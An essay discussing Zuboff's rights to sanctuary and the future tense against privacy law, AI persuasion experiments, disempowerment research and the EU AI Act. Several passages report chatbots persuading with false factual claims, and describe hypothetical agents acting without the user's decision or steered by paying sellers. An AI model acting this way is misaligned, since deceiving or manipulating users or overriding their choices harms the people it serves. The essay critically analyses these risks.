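Many people don't have the start in life that Bachelard describes, "all warm in the bosom of the house." A child whose father beats him and a wife whose husband controls her money and reads her mail have most to fear in the home, which Zuboff calls a sanctuary, and its privacy keeps outsiders from seeing what happens to them. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in the 1980s that a legal right to privacy protects men's power over women at home by telling the state to stay away. Whether legal protection of the home helps the people who live there depends a great deal on who holds power in it.

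Zuboff doesn't discuss this in her chapter on sanctuary, although two of the scholars she cites there would have led her to it. She quotes Linda McClain's 1995 article on how American law has protected the home more for the "privacies of life" than for property. The article's subtitle is "The Castle, the Sanctuary, and the Body," and the last word suggests an answer to MacKinnon. If each person's body and inner life are inviolable, rather than the house, a wife has a right to sanctuary against her husband, and the police may have to enter the house to protect it. Zuboff also cites Anita Allen, a philosopher and lawyer, for a distinction between physical and informational privacy. In *Uneasy Access* (1988), Allen argued that women had often had too much of the wrong kind of privacy, shut away in the home, and too little time and space of their own.

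On this view the right to sanctuary belongs to each person rather than to the household, and it holds against relatives as well as companies. Zuboff's own examples look different as a result. She admires the Aware Home because its occupants would have controlled all the data. But the house would have been "constantly monitoring the occupants' whereabouts and activities," and a jealous husband who ran the system could have tracked his wife from room to room. She would have had no refuge from him, even though Google received none of the data.

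The same case shows how sanctuary differs from privacy as control over data. A hospital clerk who leaks a patient's records takes away her control over information but doesn't intrude on her refuge. A smart speaker that interrupts a family's dinner with an offer intrudes on their refuge, even if it stores nothing. Sanctuary and control over data often go together, as they did for one of the ninety Spaniards who asked to have links removed from Google's search results. In *Caveat Usor*, a later essay, Zuboff writes that this woman's former husband had terrorized her, and she didn't want him to find her address. Her sanctuary in a new home depended on whether he could find it through a search engine.

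### The Fourth Amendment and Dehaye's fifteen months

American lawyers who worry about sensors in the home usually turn to the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches and seizures. Zuboff objects that it restrains only the state. Even if courts extended it to every connected device, it would not stop companies from collecting the data. She is right about the amendment, but legislatures routinely regulate companies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable in May 2018, requires companies to justify their use of personal data, sets a high standard for consent, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue.

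Zuboff calls these achievements "vital and necessary," but she doubts that individuals can make much use of them. Her example is Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a Belgian mathematician and activist who had investigated Cambridge Analytica. In December 2016 he asked Facebook for the data it had collected on him through its tracking and ad-targeting tools, which would show the web pages where it had followed him. In April 2017 he took the matter to the Irish data protection commissioner, who agreed six months later to ask Facebook for a comment. Facebook answered in March 2018, fifteen months after his request. It said the information was in a log store called Hive, separate from the databases that run the site, and that retrieving it would involve "huge technical challenges."

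For Zuboff, the refusal shows that companies let people see what they have posted and clicked, but not what the companies infer from it or how they use those inferences. She is right that few people would persist as Dehaye did. But his whole correspondence took place before the GDPR became enforceable, so it shows how weak the earlier system was. Her growth figures also predate enforcement. Between 2010 and 2017, Facebook's daily users increased by 15 percent a year in Europe and by 9 percent in the United States and Canada, although European privacy law was stricter. That may mean only that Europeans liked Facebook, since a law can change what a company does with data without making the company less popular.

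Another fact Zuboff reports supports the opposite view. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to terms under American law, so that they could no longer bring claims in Irish courts. Zuboff describes this as evasion, and it was, but Facebook probably wouldn't have made the change if it had expected the new law to be harmless.

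### Tunnels and the wall

Zuboff divides resistance to surveillance capitalism into counter-declarations and synthetic declarations. A counter-declaration is a defense, such as encryption or opting out, that protects some people but leaves surveillance capitalism in place. A synthetic declaration is a new framework of rights, laws and institutions that replaces it. She illustrates the difference with the Berlin Wall. From 1961 to the early 1980s, people dug seventy-one tunnels under the wall and several hundred escaped, but the wall stayed up. On the night of November 9, 1989, as a crowd demanded to pass, the officer on duty at Bornholmer Street ordered the gates open, and twenty thousand people went through.

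Some of her modern tunnelers are artists. Adam Harvey designed makeup and hairstyles to defeat facial recognition, and Benjamin Grosser wrote a browser extension that picks a random emotion whenever its user reacts to a Facebook post. Zuboff admires them but fears that people will get used to hiding. In an interview for The Irish Times' *‘Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie’* (2023), she again argued that individuals can't realistically opt out on their own and need a right to sanctuary.

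Zuboff's comparison is unfair to some of the defenses. A tunnel can carry only a few people and gets more dangerous as more people learn about it. Encryption works as well for a billion people as for one, and if phone makers turn it on by default, it protects people who have never heard of it. Enough counter-declarations of this kind would change the practice. The comparison works better for masks and for opting out, which takes effort from each person every time.

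It also leaves out the need to build new institutions. East Germans only needed the guards to stop keeping a gate shut, but Zuboff wants new laws and new centers of expertise able to inspect what companies do. She looks to the labor movement, whose members won bargaining rights and limits on working hours by acting together over decades. Her present-day example is None of Your Business, a group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, who in 2015 had persuaded the EU's highest court to strike down the agreement that governed data transfers to the United States. The group pools users' complaints and takes them to regulators and courts. This goes well beyond one man writing to Facebook, but it still relies on the data protection laws that Zuboff considers insufficient.

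### Epistemic rights

The epistemic rights of Zuboff's later work are rights to learn and to know, above all about one's own life. In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff calls them "the cause of which privacy is the effect." Someone can choose whether to share her secrets only if she has the first claim to know them. Like the right to the future tense, Zuboff says, these rights went without saying until something threatened them. Before writing, nobody needed a right to be forgotten, because memories faded by themselves. (Anyone who has lived in a village may doubt that they faded fast enough.)

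Her main example is the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. A search for his name still brought up the foreclosure of his home years after he had settled his debts. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice decided in his favor and established a right to be forgotten. Google's Eric Schmidt complained that the court had struck the wrong balance between this right and a right to know. Zuboff replies that only one right was at stake, the right to know about a person's past, and that the court gave it to the person instead of to Google.

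This description leaves out the people who use the search engine. Costeja González already knew about his foreclosure. He gained the power to make it harder for others to find out, and some of them, such as clients choosing a lawyer, might have had a fair reason to look. The court may well have been right that an old debt should no longer appear in searches for his name. But if the notice had concerned a conviction for stealing from clients, the public's interest would have been much stronger, and a judge would have had to weigh it. The idea of sanctuary fits his case better, since he was asking other people to leave part of his life alone.

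Epistemic rights work better against companies that know things about people that those people can't find out themselves, as in Dehaye's case. Zuboff begins her 2022 list of questions about knowledge with one that was not in her 2019 book: "what may be known?" Her earlier questions, about who knows and who decides, concern how existing knowledge is distributed. One possible answer to the new question is that nobody should produce some kinds of knowledge.

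### Abolition or regulation

By December 2025 Zuboff was calling for abolition, not just better regulation. In *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*, an interview with Nagovitch (2025) for El País, she described AI as surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand." She also applauded the EU's efforts to curb the big technology companies and urged it not to bow to pressure from Donald Trump. This support is consistent with her call for abolition, since she had told The Irish Times in 2023 that she wanted the EU's new Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act to be stepping stones. She worries that rules about how companies may collect and trade people's experience concede that they may do it.

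Critics to her left think that abolition would not go far enough. Lucas and the technology writer Evgeny Morozov object that she attacks one business model but not the capitalism, or the monopoly power, behind it. The objection has some force. Google had 91.5 percent of the European search market in 2018, and it would still have had great power over what Europeans could find if it had charged a subscription and collected no surplus data. But breaking up Google wouldn't address Zuboff's concern, because several smaller companies could all sell predictions, and competition might make them more intrusive. She does include "extreme concentrations" of the means of production among the things that new laws should interrupt, but she doesn't think antitrust law would be enough.

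Others prefer rules that officials can enforce now. Zuboff mentions a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms," an agency that would oversee complex algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. The EU already prohibits some manipulative uses of AI. The argument for this approach is that a regulator can forbid a harmful practice without first deciding whether a whole industry is legitimate. Critics can reply that regulators have often been slow and outmatched. Lucas writes that after the GDPR, organizations had to "tweak their newsletter sign-up processes" while the "data overlords marched on."

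Zuboff's precedents from labor history include both bans and limits. Legislators outlawed child labor, but they limited adults' working hours and left the factories open. A company can use predictions from customers' past behavior to send a free bet to a man who is trying to stop gambling, or to recommend a novel to someone who has just finished one, but only the free bet looks like something to outlaw.

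An abolition law would therefore have to define what it abolishes. It could allow Google to keep operating by going back to selling ads based on search terms, as it did before 2001. A ban on selling forecasts of what individuals will do would be harder to limit to technology companies, because credit scores are such forecasts and banks were buying them long before Google existed. Zuboff would have to say whether credit bureaus could continue to sell them.

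## Whether AI prediction and influence threaten these rights

Zuboff told El País in December 2025 that she regards AI as a continuation of surveillance capitalism. In an interview with The Markup, she described AI as the "computational factories" where companies turn people's data into predictions for sale. This description fits the systems that choose ads, but it fits chatbots less well, because a language model predicts the next word of a text, not what its user will do, and many users pay for the service themselves. Chatbot companies do resemble surveillance capitalists in having taken other people's writing as free raw material. But her two rights concern what happens to the people who use these systems, and some of that can be measured.

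Donald MacKenzie writes in the London Review of Books that Zuboff fears the techniques already steer people effectively and may become even more effective. For the first claim, she relies on an experiment that is now sixteen years old.

### The Facebook voting experiment

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment run on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a banner that encouraged them to vote and displayed the faces of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 saw the banner without the faces, and 613,000 saw no banner. The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Those who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no banner, or about one extra voter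 for every 256 people. Those who saw the banner without faces were no more likely to vote than those who saw no banner.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the banner brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 among the close friends of people who saw it, for a total of about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found a direct effect of 0.24 percentage points and about 270,000 extra votes. The 2012 effect was statistically significant only after they controlled for whether people had voted in 2010.

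Zuboff can point out that the banner worked only when Facebook used what it knew about who each user's friends were. But the banner was open about its purpose, and a woman who sees it, remembers the election and goes to vote has hardly lost control of her future. The danger is in choosing who sees the banner. George Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. If a company had shown such a banner only to one party's supporters, they could all have voted freely and the company might still have decided the election. It would have wronged the electorate more than the people it brought to the polls. This fits the collective reading of Zuboff's argument, in which people make a future together, better than her picture of an individual willing a future alone.

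### How far a chatbot can move people

Chatbots can influence people much more than a banner can, at least for a while. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved participants almost 12 points further than a control group. A conversation persuaded people 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

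*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the chatbots shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position being argued, 48 percent supported it after talking with a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human.

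The last of these experiments measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also volunteered for a study and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with an advertiser. But a company whose chatbot people consult every day can try to persuade them again in each conversation, so the effect of one conversation doesn't need to last for months.

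How the chatbots persuaded people matters as much as how much they persuaded them. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted a chatbot to the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. Giving people reasons normally respects their judgment, and no right should forbid it. However, people were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. Someone who changes her vote because of a dozen invented statistics has used her judgment, but on evidence that someone else falsified. The right to the future tense should cover her case, although Zuboff says much more about conditioning than about lying.

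### Whether personal data adds much

If Zuboff is right about the value of behavioral surplus, a chatbot that knows a person should persuade her much better than one that doesn't. In the 2025 experiments, researchers tested this by giving some models the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and by training others on data that also included nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no personalization method added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

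Salvi and colleagues got a different result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents a few personal details about the participant, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than with a human who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage could have been due to chance. But this study was far smaller than the other experiments, and the true increase could plausibly lie anywhere between 26 and 161 percent. The larger experiments are the better guide, and they suggest that knowing a few facts about someone does not make an argument much more persuasive.

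Zuboff could reasonably reply that a short profile reveals far less than years of searches, purchases and movements, and that the experimenters had already chosen the topic and secured the person's attention. Companies use behavioral surplus largely to find out whom to approach and when. A betting company that sends a gambler a free bet on payday is relying on timing rather than a better argument. None of these persuasion experiments tested timing, so they don't refute her theory of tuning. They do count against a common version of it, in which the company that knows most about people's inner lives will be the best at changing their minds.

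### Doctorow's objection

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow thinks Zuboff believes the industry's own advertising. *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (Doctorow, 2020) points out that critics who distrust everything else these companies say still believe what they tell advertisers about their power over the public. Advertisers' spending doesn't prove the power is real, since they could be deluded or have no alternative. Tripling the rate at which people buy a product adds few buyers if the original rate was far below 1 percent. People also get used to tricks. Zynga's game FarmVille once held millions of players with carefully timed rewards, but by 2013, two years after its peak, the company had lost half its users. Doctorow suspects that companies collect ever more data because each technique soon stops working.

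He takes the right to the future tense seriously, but he thinks monopoly is the greater threat to it. He cites a 1998 American law that bans tampering with digital locks, even for otherwise legal purposes. A company that puts such a lock in a printer can take away the owner's choice to use cheaper ink without persuading her of anything. In Zuboff's terms this is herding, so the example supports the right she describes, though he blames a different practice for violating it.

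Doctorow attributes to Zuboff the view that surveillance "literally robs us of our free will," a stronger claim than her argument needs and arguably stronger than she believes, given what she says about her own inward freedom. Her best reply starts from his figures, in which a company that raises its sales rate from 0.2 to 0.6 percent triples its sales while leaving more than 99 people in 100 unmoved. A small average effect can therefore give a company a strong motive to interfere, and it can also include great harm to a few people. Doctorow says that a "small and tragic minority" of people who play slot machines ruin themselves and deserve attention, but he denies that their vulnerability threatens society as a whole. That may be so, but a right belongs to each person, and a company that exploits one gambler's weakness violates his right whether or not it could do the same to his neighbors.

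The chatbot experiments weaken Doctorow's claim that most of these influence techniques don't work very well, but give some support to his claim that their effects don't last.

### Handing over decisions

The chatbots in those experiments were meant to change participants' minds, but most people who use chatbots go to them for help, and some ask for a great deal of it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude to classify the conversations.

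The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's sense of reality, such as by confirming their belief that a conspiracy was persecuting them. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a person had actually acted against their values, such as later regret, appeared in 0.018 percent, or about one in 5,500. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. Some people asked Claude to write every line of a romantic exchange and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, and they apparently sent what it wrote. Some who had sent messages that Claude drafted came back to say "it wasn't me."

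That sentence could have come from Zuboff's chapter on the will, but she would have trouble saying who had usurped this user's will. The user asked for the script, and no advertiser wanted her to send it. The nearest thing to a commercial motive comes from another finding, that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its models to win approval may therefore teach them to take over users' decisions, much as Facebook adopted the "Like" button because it increased comments.

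The figures may overstate or understate harm. Many conversations with the potential for harm may have done none. But a person who regrets following advice may never return to say so, and Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. The share of worrying conversations among those that users rated seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but perhaps only because different people were leaving ratings. Single conversations also can't show whether someone's judgment is getting weaker. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test how they decide without a chatbot. Even losing a skill isn't always a loss of autonomy, since a sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where she wants.

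For the right to sanctuary, the rates matter less than what people tell chatbots. They share suspicions and half-formed feelings that Zuboff thinks they need a refuge to work through. A chatbot may be such a refuge, since it is available at any hour and doesn't repeat what they say to people they know. But Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million of these conversations only because a company had the records. They used a tool designed to protect privacy, and say that nobody viewed user data without permission. Even so, the privacy of these conversations depends on the company's policies, which isn't true of a diary kept at home.

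### Agents that buy and write for people

An agent goes further than a chatbot because it acts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than ten million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

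When a woman tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding, the agent extends her will by carrying out a decision she has made. If the agent instead sees the wedding in her calendar, declines the invitation because she has a deadline, and sends her sister a warm apology, it has acted without her decision. Even if it correctly predicted what she would have done, she needed to decide for herself whether to miss the wedding, and nobody has made that decision. Promises are even harder to delegate. If the agent writes "I'll be there on Saturday" and the woman never sees the message, her sister receives a prediction that looks like a promise. The woman could authorize the agent to make small commitments for her, as executives do with their assistants, and her agreement would then bind her to them.

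Who pays affects whose purposes the agent serves. An advertiser who wants to sell a traveler a particular flight has to get her to choose it, and most people ignore most ads. If airlines can pay to influence the agent, they no longer have to persuade her. The agent buys the ticket, perhaps for $30 more than another would have cost, and she may never learn about the cheaper one. The low response rates Doctorow points to don't protect her here, because the agent now makes the decision at the point where people usually resist. This is the closest thing yet to the "guaranteed outcomes" Zuboff warned about.

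A subscription removes one reason for the company to do this but leaves others, since the company could also take commissions from sellers. Doctorow, summarizing his argument for Boing Boing (2020), wrote that under a monopoly "you're the product irrespective of whether you're paying." He has since become known for the word "enshittification." Larkin (2026) explains in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way* that it describes how platforms attract users with promises, then betray them to business clients, and finally betray the clients too. An agent that holds someone's passwords, contacts and habits would be especially hard to leave at the second stage. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* attributes the problem to the priorities of the companies that own the platforms, and also expects people to start writing for the web to win the attention of AIs. Sellers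 could use such writing to mislead even an honest agent.

The law has long dealt with human agents who have divided loyalties. A broker who secretly takes money from the other side generally breaches a duty to the client, even if the client gets a fair price. A similar duty for software agents would protect the woman booking her flight better than a rule about how she pays for the service.

### Véliz on prediction as power

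The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the danger starts earlier, with prediction itself. In *Prophecy* (2026), she argues that predictions about people are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge," as quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). Her history runs from Roman astrologers to the systems that, according to Hertford College's summary, now determine whether people can get a loan, a job or an organ transplant. She agrees with Zuboff that surveillance and prediction work together and take away people's control over their own lives. But for Zuboff, companies watch people because predictions sell, and the worst harm comes when they start to shape behavior. Véliz calls prediction one of digital technology's "original sins" in a passage from the book's postscript reprinted by Ethics Unwrapped.

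Véliz's account applies to a borrower whom a lender refuses because of her credit score. Without a loan she can't build a record of repayment, so the forecast keeps her in the position that seemed to justify it. Véliz can say that the lender helped shape the borrower's future while claiming only to describe it. Her account also applies where nobody sells anything, such as when a hospital ranks patients.

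Véliz goes too far if she means that predicting people is wrong in general. Someone has to decide who gets a donated organ, and a doctor who refused to consider which patient was likely to survive would not be respecting anyone's agency. Véliz also holds that statements about the future are never facts. Martin Cohen, who reviewed her book for The Philosopher, objects that it is a fact that the sun will rise in the east tomorrow. Véliz's ethical argument doesn't depend on her claim about facts. Even if there is no fact yet about whether a borrower will repay, a lender can have good or bad evidence about it, and can owe the borrower an explanation in either case.

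Cohen also complains that Véliz's remedy is to opt out of society and enjoy missing the "trickeries of the prophets." Zuboff would call that a counter-declaration. But Véliz's postscript also calls for good laws, so she and Zuboff are closer on politics than Cohen's review suggests.

### Losing influence without anyone taking it

Zuboff and Véliz both describe powerful people who gain from controlling others. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people might lose control of their future without anyone intending it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well now partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept humans in charge would lose to companies that didn't. Wages would shrink, so people would have less power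 as consumers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, because companies that got rich by replacing people could use their money to influence policy.

Zuboff made a similar argument on a smaller scale when she compared General Motors with Google. In both accounts, the powerful treat people decently partly because they need them. But Zuboff considers surveillance capitalism a rogue form of an otherwise tolerable system, while Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary competition is enough to cause the problem. In their view, a company that sold no predictions and manipulated nobody would still contribute to it, so abolishing the trade in behavioral data would not stop it.

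Their scenario is a contested forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress and that voters won't use their power to protect themselves while they still have it. But if the scenario is even possible, it shows a limit to Zuboff's approach. A right is always against somebody, as Searle says, and here there may be nobody in particular to claim it against. A man in such a world might keep every promise he made, with no company steering him, and still have no say in anything larger than his household. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a link between this society-wide scenario and individual choices: before people have to compete with AI systems working alone, they will probably compete with people who let AI make many of their decisions.

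### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the closest thing in force to a legal right to the future tense. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques," but only if the system distorts a person's behavior by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to her or others. The company need not have intended the distortion. A companion rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

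A chatbot that used invented facts to talk people out of their savings would probably fall under the ban. The BUY button that appears at the end of a run would not, because an unwanted pair of shoes is not significant harm and, according to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves. The free bet is a harder case. A gambler may lose a lot of money, but he knows what a free bet is. A regulator would have to show that the timing impaired his decision and that he would not have gambled anyway. On the account of the right defended earlier, the size of his loss and what he would otherwise have done should matter less.

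The remote shutoff of a car also falls outside the ban, but because it removes an option without manipulating anyone's judgment. The driver has to rely on contract and consumer law instead. The same is true of much of what AI agents may do. If an agent buys a ticket that is $30 more expensive because an airline paid for the choice, the traveler has made no decision that could be distorted, and the harm to her is $30. Across ten million users, the extra charges would total $300 million, and the ban would probably not apply to any of them.
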